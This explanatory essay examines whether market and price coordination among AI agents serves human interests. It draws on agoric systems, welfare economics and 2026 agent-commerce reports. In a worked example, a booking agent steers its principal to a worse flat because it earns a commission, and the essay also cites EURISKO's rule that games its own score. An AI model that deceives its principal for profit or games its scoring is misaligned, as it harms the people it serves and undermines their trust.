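# Whether market coordination among AI agents keeps them serving human interests

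## What does it mean for prices to coordinate AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as searching, buying, selling or hiring other systems, with little human direction. When many agents work for many different people, there has to be a way to settle which agent does which job and who gets the result. A central program could assign the work. Under price coordination, agents instead make offers to one another, accept or refuse them, and pay, and those payments determine what gets done. People have long run much of their own economy this way, and in 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed it for software.

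The Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) expects a very large market among agents to grow up by accident, with few barriers between it and the ordinary economy, unless people deliberately design something else. If this is right, it matters a good deal whether that market serves people, and which people it serves.

### One purchase, step by step

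In this fictional example, Nora wants to rent a flat for a week in July. She tells her agent that the flat should be near the beach, quiet, and easy for her mother, who walks with a cane, and that it can cost at most $1,200. The agent then acts on her request, using her money. Economists call Nora the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.

1. Nora's agent buys a list of forty free flats from a search agent for 50 cents. Two other search agents offered the same thing, but one charged more and the other had a record of listing flats that already had tenants.
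2. It drops thirty-five of the flats and pays a checking agent $2 apiece to study photographs and street maps of the remaining five, looking for stairs and steep lanes.
3. One flat stands out. Another agent wants it for the same week, on behalf of a man called Idris. The owner's agent takes bids, Idris's agent stops at $1,000, and Nora's agent wins at $1,010.
4. Nora looks at the flat and says yes, and her agent pays the owner.

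The checking agent agreed to look at Nora's five flats because $2 covered its computing costs and left a profit for the company that runs it. Suppose that in July it gets three times as many requests as it can handle, and its price rises to $3. Clients who hardly care about stairs stop asking, so the checks go to those who care more or simply have more money. The higher profit also leads another developer to start selling checks. More effort now goes into checking stairs and less into something else, though no person or program planned the change.

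People made some of the decisions. Nora set the task and the ceiling and approved the result, the owner chose to let the flat, and developers chose what the search agent and the checking agent sell. But no person picked the search agent, rejected the thirty-five flats or placed a bid. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so humans often cannot supervise them in real time and must set limits beforehand. Nora's $1,200 ceiling is one such limit.

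Her final approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because she sees only one of the forty flats. In *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, Manchon (2026) argues that people using real shopping agents have the same problem, because they get a short list with a sentence of explanation and cannot tell whether the ranking reflects quality or a seller's payment. Final approval is also optional. Fortune (2026) reported an example from Jack Forestell, the product chief of the card network Visa, in which a customer tells ChatGPT they want wireless headphones for under $150, and the chatbot finds a pair and buys it.

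### What a price takes in and what it leaves out

Part of the appeal of such a market is that it could lower transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, bargaining with them, and writing and enforcing agreements. A $2 stair check is hard to buy from a person because arranging it by telephone would cost both sides more than $2 of their time. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect agents to cut these costs substantially by doing market research and checking prices on their own. Prices can then coordinate jobs that were previously too small to be worth arranging.

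Willingness to pay, the most a buyer would give for something, decided who got the flat. Nora would have gone to $1,200 and Idris to $1,000. Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need, so Nora's higher limit doesn't show that she wanted the flat more. Perhaps $1,000 is most of what Idris earns in a month and he would have spent it on the only week he gets with his daughter, while Nora would hardly notice the money. The bids don't reflect these differences. Tomašev and colleagues sketch a gentler variant, in which two assistants want the same holiday booking and one pays the other to give way, so that the one giving way has more to spend on its user's other requests. Idris would then get some compensation, but the amount would still depend on how high his agent could credibly have bid.

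Nora's agent also had to judge how quiet each place was. No listing included a measurement of this, so the agent used past guests' noise scores. Such a score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people value that is harder to measure. It may be a poor one, because most of the guests who left scores may have come in February and never heard the bar downstairs, which opens in May. Hadfield and Koh compare the difficulty to writing contracts. People can't spell out in advance how they would choose among everything an agent might find, just as they can't draft a contract that covers every case. The agent has to fill the gaps, and it is likely to use what it can measure.

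An old couple live above the flat. Every Saturday in summer, new guests drag their suitcases in at midnight and wake them. The couple had no part in the deal between Nora and the owner, and the $1,010 includes nothing for their lost sleep. Their lost sleep is an externality, which is a harm or benefit to someone outside a trade that the price doesn't reflect. An externality can also be welcome, as when Nora writes an honest review that helps later guests and nobody pays her for it.

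### Three meanings of "serving human interests"

Whether the agents in this story served human interests depends on which humans we mean, and people use the phrase "human interests" in at least three ways.

It can mean *doing what the payer wants*. Nora's agent succeeds if Nora gets the week she hoped for. Even this narrow standard is hard to meet. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) lists three ways to fail: principals may not have worked out their own goals, they may fail to convey them, and the agent may carry them out badly. Nora might forget that her mother cannot step into a bathtub. She might say "near the beach" and get a flat on the cliff above it. Or the agent might book June when she asked for a different month.

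Current AI models often fail to find out what a customer wants. Visa (2026) ran 22 models through 15 shopping tasks in which a simulated customer leaves important requirements unsaid, and the model has to discover them by conversation and then buy the right thing or decline to buy. The models passed 57.2% of runs, ranging from 28.9% for the worst model to 82.2% for the best, and they passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. In 54% of the failed runs, or nearly a quarter of all runs, the model still bought something. Some of those purchases may have been suitable, because a model also fails if it picks a suitable product without having uncovered every requirement.

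A wider meaning is *meeting the combined demand of everyone with money*. Idris counts here as well as Nora, and so does every other client of the checking agent, but each counts by the dollars he or she can offer, and someone with no money does not count at all. Korinek and Balwit describe a formal relative of this standard. Economists often score an outcome by adding up the wellbeing, or utility, of every member of society: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. If each person's utility simply equals the amount that person consumes, the best outcome is the one with the largest total consumption, whoever gets it. Take $100 of consumption from Idris and give it to Nora, and W stays the same. Most people would say that something had got worse. (The first welfare theorem, the best-known formal result in favour of markets, is silent on this too, since it concerns only whether anyone could gain without someone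 else losing.)

Agents can fall short of this standard even when each buyer has little reason to complain. Hadfield and Koh note that when an agent's choices differ from its user's real preferences, the user may get the wrong goods, and prices may also stop reflecting how much buyers value one good relative to others. The damage to prices stays small if there are many buyers and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. It doesn't stay small if, for example, most shopping agents lean towards the same marketplace.

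The widest meaning is *promoting the welfare of everyone affected*. Under this meaning, the couple upstairs now count, and Idris's week with his daughter counts for what it is worth to him. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to others, and socially aligned when it takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, the system is not directly aligned, but if he doesn't mind and carries on, it is doing what he wanted and the failure is only one of social alignment.

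"The welfare of everyone affected" is a somewhat vague standard, but it can still be used to judge some outcomes. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method, short of letting one person dictate, turns the preferences of many individuals into a complete and rational ranking for society. They therefore settle for a partial ranking, made up of the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that saving lives is good. The standard also permits some harm. A company that improves its product hurts its rivals, and most societies accept that as long as customers benefit and the company obeys the law. The standard doesn't determine how much sleep a seaside holiday is worth, but it does require counting the couple's sleep.

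Prices give agents a reason to please whoever is paying, and competition among agents can extend that to anyone who might pay. It is an open question whether price coordination also keeps agents working for the welfare of everyone affected, including people with little money and people outside the trade. Even the payers may get only what can be measured, and lose what the measurements were meant to represent.

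### How much of this exists in late 2026

People can already have an agent make a purchase for them, but agents that hire other agents to help are much rarer. In late 2025, Visa had counted only hundreds of agent purchases in its programme, all made under controlled conditions. By late 2026, Meta's Muse, ChatGPT and Grok were all completing orders for shoppers. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that orders handled by an agent from finding the product to paying for it reached 197 times their 2025 peak-season level between 26 and 30 November 2026, across merchants in Forter's network.

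That growth started from almost nothing. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion over the same weekend a year earlier, so the agents' share was around one dollar in two thousand. The consultancy Bain put agents at 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). Bain's numbers imply that a typical agent order is about half the size of an ordinary one, whereas Forter has agent orders averaging $218 against $98 for direct purchases. The two firms must be looking at different shops or counting different things. Either way the total is small, and lack of trust may be one reason. In a Visa survey from September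 2026, 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them.

Shops are another obstacle. Amazon bars all outside agents from its site, and blocked Muse in September 2026. Coach and Gap let agents browse but not check out. Walmart admits approved agents within limits that the customer sets, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Goswami (2026) attributes the resistance to advertising: an agent that goes straight to a product is worth less to retailers like Amazon than a person looking at their pages, because they can sell the person's attention to advertisers and pitch extra purchases.

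The fight has also reached the courts, where one issue was who is acting when an agent shops. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser that can place orders for its user, and a federal judge blocked Comet from the store. On 4 August 2026 an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out that order, treating the shopper as the one acting and the agent as a tool. Manchon quotes its reasoning that, because the agent acts only on instruction, "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers." The underlying case continues.

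Muse is free to use, and Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover its running costs with transaction fees on the purchases the agent makes. A company that relies on such fees earns nothing when its agent advises against a purchase, even when that is the better advice.

Payments between agents (the 50-cent list and the $2 check) are the least established part of Nora's purchase so far, and good figures for them are hard to find. Investors are funding something similar. PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026) describes companies building online services for agents to use, since today's search engines, browsers and phone lines are designed for people.

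## Why did the designers of software markets expect them to serve people?

The small payments between Nora's agent and its helpers follow a design that Miller and Drexler published in 1988, in three papers on what they called agoric systems (from *agora*, Greek for marketplace). An agoric system is software whose parts own resources and trade them at prices. They thought such a system might serve people better than anything programmers could plan, and later writers have applied much of their reasoning to advanced AI.

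### Rent, bids and royalties

In the main paper, *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), owners charge programs for storage and processor time. Miller and Drexler call these programs "objects", which can be anything from a small piece of code to a large database. A program passes its costs on to whichever programs or people use it, and may add a royalty for its author. Ultimately, a human user pays for everything. If that user also owns the machine and all the programs, the payments return to the user, but the prices still show which activities cost more than they are worth.

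Drexler and Miller work out the details in *Incentive Engineering* (1988). Landlords own the storage space, and an auction sets the rent. A program that others rely on can pay its rent by charging them a retainer. A program that nobody uses earns nothing, so it falls behind on rent and the landlord evicts it, which frees the space.

Ordinary systems free space by deleting data that no other part of the system refers to. This is difficult when useless programs on different companies' machines refer to one another in a ring. No company can see that the whole ring is useless, and the companies may not trust each other enough to move the programs to one place and check. Under the rent scheme, nobody has to check, because the ring earns nothing from outside and soon runs out of money for rent.

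Processor time is harder to sell. A program has to be running in order to raise its bid, and the chance to run is exactly what it is bidding for. Drexler and Miller therefore let bids rise by themselves:

bid = starting bid + (rate of increase × time spent waiting)

The highest bidder gets the next slice of time and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose urgent jobs keep arriving, each bidding 10, while a backup program's bid starts at zero and rises by 2 every second. Just after five seconds, the backup program outbids the urgent jobs, runs, and pays 10. Unimportant work waits but eventually runs, as long as its owner can pay and the market price doesn't rise forever. Charging the second-highest bid also makes bidding simpler, because a bidder does best to bid the most it is willing to pay and gains nothing by guessing what rivals will offer.

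### Property rights inside a computer

All this requires that programs be able to own things. Miller and Drexler thought programmers had already invented half of ownership, without realizing it, in a practice called encapsulation. It prevents one part of a program from directly reading or changing the inside of another part, so it has to send that part a request instead. Programmers adopted it because large programs kept breaking when one part changed data another part relied on. Miller and Drexler took a passage in which the economist Friedrich Hayek explains why the law gives each person a protected range of decisions, replaced the people with pieces of software, and found that it still made sense.

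Property lets its owner plan. A farmer sows wheat expecting that nobody will drive cattle over it in June, and a programmer can rely on encapsulated data staying as the program left them. Property also lets people keep what they earn and makes them pay for what they use, but software lacked these incentives. Miller and Drexler's example is a common scheduler that gives every running process an equal turn. A process that starts ten copies of itself gets eleven turns, leaving less time for the other processes. If programs had to buy their processor time, the extra copies would cost their owner money.

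Property might be more secure in software than among people. The law can usually only punish a thief afterwards, whereas a programming language or operating system can make some kinds of theft impossible. Miller and Drexler favour capability security, in which a program can contact another program only if it made that program, was created with access to it, or received access in a message from a program that already had it.

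### From human money to useful programs

Given secure property, the argument that an agoric system will serve people goes roughly like this:

1. People put money into the system, and programs can neither print it nor take it from one another.
2. A program can therefore gain money only by supplying something that another party chooses to buy.
3. Programs that only pay each other gain nothing as a group and still owe rent, so they go broke unless someone outside the group wants what they make.
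4. Anyone who traces the payments back far enough finds a person who wanted something.
5. Programs that earn more than they spend can buy more memory and processor time and make copies of themselves, while programs that earn less shrink or disappear.
6. Over time, most of the surviving programs will be ones whose work people pay for, directly or through a chain of other programs.

The third step was a response to a failure in EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat in which rules of thumb competed for processing time. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) describes what happened. Rules scored one another for "interestingness", and one rule reached the maximum score just by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others judged interesting. Lenat dealt with such problems partly by freezing some of the judging rules, but frozen rules can't improve. Miller and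 Drexler proposed replacing the score with money that no rule could create. Rules would then have to get money from others, who would have little reason to pay for useless work.

This works well against programs that award value to themselves or to allied programs, but much less well against a program that deceives the person paying.

The argument is also appealing because people need to judge only the end result. Nora doesn't have to know which map company the checking agent uses. If the maps are bad, the checks will be too, and Nora will go elsewhere, which gives the checking agent a reason to find better maps.

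However, the argument supports only the narrower meanings of "serving human interests". Miller and Drexler write that programs will become good at meeting the criteria of whoever provides the money. That includes Nora and, when there are many buyers, everyone with money to spend, but none of the six steps includes the couple upstairs or a person with nothing to offer.

The design doesn't protect the place of people in general, either. Miller and Drexler say openly that humans guide the system because they fund it, and that they have no other special privilege. They also imagine programs that hire people, or that lease space and buy new hardware as an investment. The fourth step would be much weaker if such programs came to hold most of the money.

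### Selection in markets and in nature

Miller and Drexler argue in *Comparative Ecology* that the rules of a setting determine which behaviour survives in it, and that markets and nature have different rules. On their view, survival of the fittest program in a market need not produce parasites, even though natural selection has produced tapeworms.

The designers' argument begins with a tournament run by Robert Axelrod, who invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated game. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, cheating scores higher whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, though, a very simple program called TIT FOR TAT won. It cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move.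 Axelrod also simulated a population in which successful programs multiplied. Cheats did well while there were plenty of trusting players to exploit, but as those players disappeared, the cheats lost out to TIT FOR TAT.

In an ideal market, force is impossible, so a program can get what it needs only by offering something in return. Miller and Drexler expect the lasting strategy there to be productive selling and wary buying. Sellers in the same trade still compete, but by trying to be more useful to customers. In nature, an animal can take what it needs by force, so the lasting strategies are what Miller and Drexler call "teeth and armor", and both take a great deal of effort. Even trees are in an arms race, growing huge trunks to get above their neighbours' leaves when all of them could have stayed as low as grass and collected the same light. Industries are connected mostly by selling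 to one another, rather than by eating one another as species are.

The contrast between markets and nature is persuasive, but it depends almost entirely on the market's rules. If force is allowed, or if buyers can't tell when someone has cheated them, the market becomes more like nature. Axelrod's cheats flourished as long as there were others they could exploit. Miller and Drexler call many of their points hypotheses to be tested by running real systems with outside contributors.

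Selection could also be stronger in a software market than in a human one. When a firm fails, its managers can learn from the mistake and try something else. A software market would reward and copy successful programs and eliminate the others. Miller and Drexler compare this to social Darwinism but don't object to it, since a program isn't hurt when it goes broke. But stronger selection speeds up progress towards whatever buyers reward, including convincing imitations of good work.

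### Knowledge that no planner has

Miller and Drexler also took from Hayek a reason to prefer markets that would apply even if every program were well-meaning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the main problem of an economy is that nobody has all the facts. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived, and it is lost when officials combine it into statistics, so he thought no central board could collect it in time.

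Prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source of supply has gone or somebody has found a new use for it. Most users never learn which, but they see a higher price and use less tin or switch to substitutes, leaving more for the users who will pay most. The makers of the substitutes then adjust too, and the adjustments spread through the economy.

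A program can respond in the same way when it has to choose between storing an answer and working it out again each time. *Markets and Computation* gives the rule:

store the answer if cost of storage < (rate of requests × cost of recomputing)

If storage costs 3 cents an hour and each recomputation costs 1 cent, the program should store any answer it will probably use more than three times an hour. If the price of memory doubles, the program should store only answers it will probably use more than six times an hour. Every program on the machine can make this adjustment without information about other programs' demand for memory.

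Hayek's argument is a serious objection to having one central AI system run everything, even a kind one. A very capable system could process far more facts than Hayek's board, but it would still have to learn from Nora that her mother walks with a cane. However, the argument doesn't show that prices direct resources to the people who need them most. Hayek considers it very significant that users of tin don't need to know why it has become scarce. This saves everyone a lot of trouble, but it also means the price rises in the same way whether the new buyer is making medical equipment or toy soldiers.

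Miller and Drexler wanted markets to handle only some of the coordination among programs. They cite the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if prices coordinate production so well. He answered that transaction costs often make it cheaper to give an instruction when the job is small. Miller and Drexler expected small programs to band together into "firms" for the same reason, with central direction inside each firm and trade outside it.

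### The idea applied to advanced AI

Thirty years later, Drexler returned to the subject, this time with AI systems instead of ordinary programs. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each perform bounded tasks, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Some of them would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything. Earlier work on superintelligence had usually been about a single agent pursuing a goal. In a talk at the EA Global conference (2018), Drexler described agents as one kind of product among many that such a technology would supply.

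Prices are less prominent here than in the 1988 papers. Drexler relies more on narrow tasks, on models that predict what people would approve of, and on services that compete with and check one another. He accepts that this arrangement has many risks. Competition may favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good, and the same abilities could produce addictive products or help people with bad intentions.

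Drexler claims that general, self-directed agents would offer no compelling advantage over a good set of services. This may be true for the economy as a whole, but it is less plausible for an individual owner. Someone who wants more money would pay a lot for an agent that can earn it with hardly any supervision, whether or not the rest of the economy gains anything.

Miller took the idea in a more political direction in *Gaming the future* (Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, 2022), which looks for technologies that help people and machines cooperate voluntarily. Duettmann (2024) has since published a simplified version online, and one of the revised chapters, *Skim the Manual* (2025), describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already serves human interests. A customer can send a parcel without knowing the lorry timetables, and the post office clerk doesn't need to know that it is a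 birthday present. Millions of such arrangements combine the knowledge of people who will never meet. The book recommends bringing many different AI systems into this web of voluntary dealings, with none of them strong enough to overpower the rest. This seems safer to the three writers than building one dominant system and hoping that it has the right goals.

Duettmann's main evidence is the historical record. Around 1820, nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day, and by 2015 only about one in ten did. Trade surely deserves a good part of the credit. But for nearly all of that time, people did the work as well as the buying, so economic growth depended on their labor and employers had to pay them for it. Governments also helped by taxing, regulating and building sewers. The record doesn't show how well people would do in an economy that had little use for their work.

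The economist Robin Hanson has considered that situation and is fairly relaxed about it. Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, lists Hanson's "Prefer Law to Values" (October 2009) among the main pieces in a long argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Hanson asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. Most people would want friends nearby, low prices and safety from theft, and wouldn't study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should regard a future of vastly more capable robots in much the same way. Humans would have few skills left to sell, but they could live comfortably on what they own, as long as the robots respected property. Hanson hopes the robots would keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, which would give them a reason not to undermine it. *Seek Peace,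 Not Values* adds that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to live in peace with others who look, talk and act differently.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that people can get a lot from trading with the world economy, but would get far more if its main goal were to please them. Hanson could answer that good law is easier to achieve than a machine with exactly the right goals, and he may well be right. Two other objections are more worrying. The first is that Hanson's retirees need savings, and many people have none. The second is that law protects only those whom the powerful include in it. Orangutans, for example, have had no share in the peaceful trade that has been very good for humans, and they have lost much of their forest.

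### What the argument takes for granted

These writers differ on a good deal, but their case for markets needs at least four things to be true:

- Trade is voluntary, so that each party can refuse a bad offer and has somewhere else to go.
- Property is secure, for people as well as for programs.
- The demand comes from people in the end, so that pleasing customers means pleasing humans.
- Buyers can judge what they are buying, at least well enough to avoid a bad seller the next time.

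Miller and Drexler discuss several of the weak points themselves, including theft. They are confident that encapsulation can stop one program from stealing from another, but a computer's owner can still open the case. They suggest keeping valuable software in guarded buildings and letting customers use it over a network, or putting it in sealed boxes that erase their own keys if someone tampers with them. They also expect large systems to be spread over many machines, which would make them harder to steal.

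They don't think software can rule out fraud in the same way. An automatic rule against fraud would have to understand every promise programs could make to each other and recognise any breach. They summarise the profit motive as an instruction to do what people will pay for, but to "cheat customers, if your reputation won't catch up with you." They hope that reputation usually will catch up. A new seller could post a cash bond that it forfeits if the work is bad. Rating services could pose as ordinary customers, so that sellers can't tell which jobs are tests.

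Miller and Drexler make this last suggestion only for services whose quality somebody can judge. Checking whether a program has found the right entry in a table is easy, but Nora will find out how quiet her flat is only after she has paid for it, and she may never rent from that owner again.

Miller and Drexler are much more optimistic about harm to outsiders, perhaps because they were thinking mainly about what happens inside computers. Processor time, memory and network capacity can all have owners, so they see no need for a shared resource like the open air, which everybody uses and anybody can pollute. But agents that rent flats affect people outside the computer, and assigning owners to computing resources does not reduce the noise neighbours hear on Saturday night.

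In their 1988 papers, Miller and Drexler also list problems they don't solve: monopolies, booms and slumps, and public goods such as street lighting, which benefit people whether or not they have paid. They think clever design can make many public goods sellable, but call the remaining cases "intractable in a market framework". For monopolies and slumps, they advise building a market without safeguards and seeing what happens. This is reasonable for an experiment on a few computers, but less so for an economy that people depend on.

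### Why hardly anyone built one

Programmers have known about agoric systems for decades, but few have built anything like the original design. In 1988, Miller and Drexler explained why nobody had yet done so. In small systems, they wrote, the overhead of accounting and bargaining outweighs the benefits. Better programming tools had also let small teams whose members trusted each other write larger and larger programs without a market. Many people on the big research networks worked for universities, where programmers already gained a reputation by sharing useful software. Miller and Drexler expected the case for markets to improve as systems grew.

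Systems did grow, but computing also became very cheap while programmers stayed expensive. It made little sense to spend a week of a programmer's time on a bidding strategy that would save a few dollars of memory. The parts of a program also usually have the same owner, so they have nothing to bargain over. A market can even make such a program worse. Suppose it is most efficient to keep a single copy of a large table of data. The part that holds the table is then a monopolist, and if it sets its price to maximise profit, other parts will waste memory on private copies to avoid paying. A sensible programmer would drop the market and let every part use the table for free.

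Computing markets have done better when they deal in larger quantities. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Google, where users bid for quotas, which are bundles of computing resources for long-term use. A simulated auction finds a uniform price for each resource. It runs slowly enough for people to look at the prices and change their plans, whereas the rising bids of 1988 would have decided which job ran in the next fraction of a second. Miller has continued to work on the original idea as chief scientist of Agoric, a company whose business is smart contracts, programs that carry out agreements automatically.

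AI agents remove some of the old obstacles. Nora's agent and the checking agent have different owners, so they have something to bargain over, and a $2 job is large enough to be worth charging for. An AI agent can also negotiate from a few sentences of instructions, whereas in 1988 somebody would have had to write a specialised "business agent" to negotiate for a simple program.

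## Whose interests do prices count?

If AI agents come to trade with one another on a large scale, the first welfare theorem describes when the outcome will be efficient, in the narrow sense that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A market can meet every condition of the theorem and still produce almost nothing for most people.

### The first welfare theorem

The theorem is about competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand and no buyer or seller can move the price alone. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. According to the theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, provided that:

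- each person buys the bundle of goods they like best among those they can afford, and each firm makes as much profit as it can
- everyone would always like a little more of something
- everything people care about has a price, and buyers know what they are buying
- trades have no unpriced effects on outsiders.

The proof consists of adding up shopping bills. Suppose the market has reached equilibrium, and a planner proposes a different way to share out what the economy can produce. Under the plan, Nora is better off and nobody is worse off.

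1. At market prices, Nora's bundle in the plan must cost more than the one she bought. Otherwise she would have bought it.
2. Everyone else's bundle in the plan must cost at least as much as the one they bought. If it were cheaper, they could have bought it and spent the change on a little extra, which would have left them better off than they are.
3. Everything in the plan, taken together, therefore costs more than everything people bought.
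4. But firms were already making the most valuable output they could at those prices, so the economy can't produce a collection of goods worth more. The planner has promised goods that can't exist.

This works however much money each person had at the start. If one person owned everything and everyone else went hungry, the outcome could still be Pareto efficient, because the only way to feed the others would be to take something from the owner.

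### Ana and Ben

Suppose two people want the same hour on a powerful computer. Ana wants it to plan a holiday and bids $500, which she will hardly miss. Ben is ill and wants a diagnosis, but he bids $50, which is all he has, so Ana gets the hour.

This is Pareto efficient. Ana wouldn't give up the hour for less than $500 and Ben can't offer her more than $50, so no deal between them would leave both better off.

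Now suppose that each has a budget of $275. Ana has other things to pay for and offers only $100 for a holiday plan. Ben offers $250 and gets the hour. This is Pareto efficient too, because Ana wouldn't pay Ben enough to make him give it up. Only their budgets differ between the two cases. Ben is just as ill, and Ana's holiday would be just as nice. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

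The economist Takashi Negishi worked out how much each person counts in such a market. As Negishi proved in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility:

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ, where αᵢ = 1 ÷ (the extra utility that person i would get from one more dollar)

An extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the poor person's interests get less weight. If utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, as economists often assume, the weights are proportional to wealth. Someone with a hundred times as much money as another person then counts a hundred times as much. An extra dollar also does a hundred times as much for the poorer person, so the two effects cancel, and a dollar's worth of benefit counts the same whoever receives it.

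Nobody chose these weights, and the formula only describes what the market already does. But economists sometimes also use the weights to judge policies. Elizabeth Stanton argued in a paper that the resulting policies are best only if global redistribution is impossible. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper replies that they aren't best even then. A government that couldn't redistribute any money could still give each person's wellbeing equal weight when choosing policies, whereas Negishi's weights multiply every effect on a person by that person's wealth.

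There is still a decent case for allocating computing time by bids. Bidding costs Ben money, so his bid is better evidence than a claim to be desperate, which anybody can make. If officials gave out computing time according to need, they would have to compare everyone's reasons, and people would exaggerate. Among people with similar wealth, bids are a fairly good guide to who wants something most, but they are a poor guide between Ana and Ben, as they were between Nora and Idris.

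### If wages disappear

Wages make this weighting much less harsh than it could be. A person's budget comes from three main sources:

budget = wages + income from assets + transfers

Many people own very little but can sell their work, which gives them a claim on what the economy produces. It also supports a moral defence of prices. If Ana earned her $500 by nursing, she has already done something for others in return for her holiday.

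In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) warns that wages could stop being a reliable way to distribute claims on output if AI systems did a large share of the work. In the extreme case, the first term in the budget falls to zero. People with shares or land still have an income, but everyone else depends on transfers, and anyone who receives none has no budget. Negishi's proof assumes that everyone starts with goods of some value, which keeps every weight above zero. If work were worth nothing, people who own nothing else would no longer meet that assumption.

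The first welfare theorem could still hold in this economy. It would be Pareto efficient for agents to work entirely for the owners of assets.

There is no clear sign of such a change so far. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents could speed up a shift of income from workers to owners, but describes the evidence on jobs as mixed. Studies of whole economies find relatively stable employment, while studies of the industries most exposed to AI find less hiring of junior staff and steady or growing employment of senior staff. Most of this evidence predates autonomous agents.

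One could also argue that small budgets won't matter much if AI makes everything cheap, and this is a good argument for anything that firms can make more of. If an hour of computing cost five cents, Ana and Ben could both buy one, and Ben would get his diagnosis even though his weight was still tiny. Ruan points out that the price of a digital good can fall almost to zero while its benefit remains immense. The argument is weaker for energy, land and minerals, which Ruan expects may stay scarce, along with computing infrastructure. The price of electricity depends on what other people would pay for it, so if the owners of data centres will pay more than Ben can, he could get his five-cent diagnosis and still be unable to heat his flat.

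### When an agent does the choosing

The first welfare theorem normally assumes that the person who makes a choice is also the person who lives with it. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for an economy in which AI agents choose on people's behalf. In this paper, from April, an agent acts on an objective U, while its principal's actual welfare is W. The gap between them is:

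D = U − W

An agent may also hire another agent, which may hire a third. Each agent can add its own gap, and the total at the end of the chain is the sum of these gaps.

Suppose that Nora's agent lets a booking agent choose between two flats. Nora's agent slightly overrates the flat above the bar, because it relies on noise scores that guests left in February. The booking agent earns a commission on that flat and rates it higher still. These are invented scores out of ten:

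| | Quiet flat | Flat above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's welfare | 8 | 6 |
| Her agent's score | 8 | 7 |
| The booking agent's score | 7 | 9 |
| Gap at the end of the chain | −1 | +3 |

For the flat above the bar, Nora's agent adds a gap of 1 and the booking agent adds 2, for a total of 3. Nora's agent would have chosen the quiet flat on its own. The booking agent chooses the flat above the bar, and Nora loses 2 points of welfare.

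Perrier also derives a limit on how much a principal can lose in this way:

loss ≤ D(chosen option) − D(best option) ≤ 2 × (the largest gap for any option, ignoring its sign)

For Nora, the first limit is 3 − (−1) = 4, and the second is 2 × 3 = 6. The agent scored its chosen flat at least as high as the best one, so the difference in gaps must be at least as large as Nora's loss. An agent that overrates every flat by the same amount does no harm, because it still picks the right one. Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel along a chain. However, the formula requires U and W to be on the same scale, and nobody has a reliable score for Nora's welfare.

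Perrier then shows that the theorem survives under seven conditions:

1. Society has settled in advance whose welfare counts.
2. Every right that affects people's welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection.
3. Each agent's objective matches its principal's welfare, or some charge leads the agent to choose as if it did.
4. Nobody can manipulate other people's beliefs or wants without paying for it or facing regulation.
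5. Prices reflect the quality and origin of what people buy, and who is liable if it goes wrong.
6. Everyone takes prices as given, and the people whose welfare counts get the best bundle they can afford.
7. A small change in what a person buys could always make that person slightly better off.

The proof adds up shopping bills as before, but the bundles now include rights as well as goods, and each agent's costs go on its principal's bill.

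The result is sound, but its conditions exclude much of what people worry about. The third is especially demanding. Perrier suggests that liability, audits or disclosure of how developers trained an agent could make up for a gap. But to set the right charge for the booking agent, a regulator would need to know which flat Nora would have chosen, which is what the agents got wrong. The theorem also shows only that the outcome is efficient. Ben would still lose the auction even if his agent and Ana's represented them perfectly.

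The first condition also affects whose interests count. Perrier's model always counts humans, and it lets a society decide whether to count some AI systems too. Perrier doesn't claim that any present system has welfare. Whether an outcome is efficient can depend on who counts. If AI systems counted and owned most of the wealth, producing mainly for them could be efficient.

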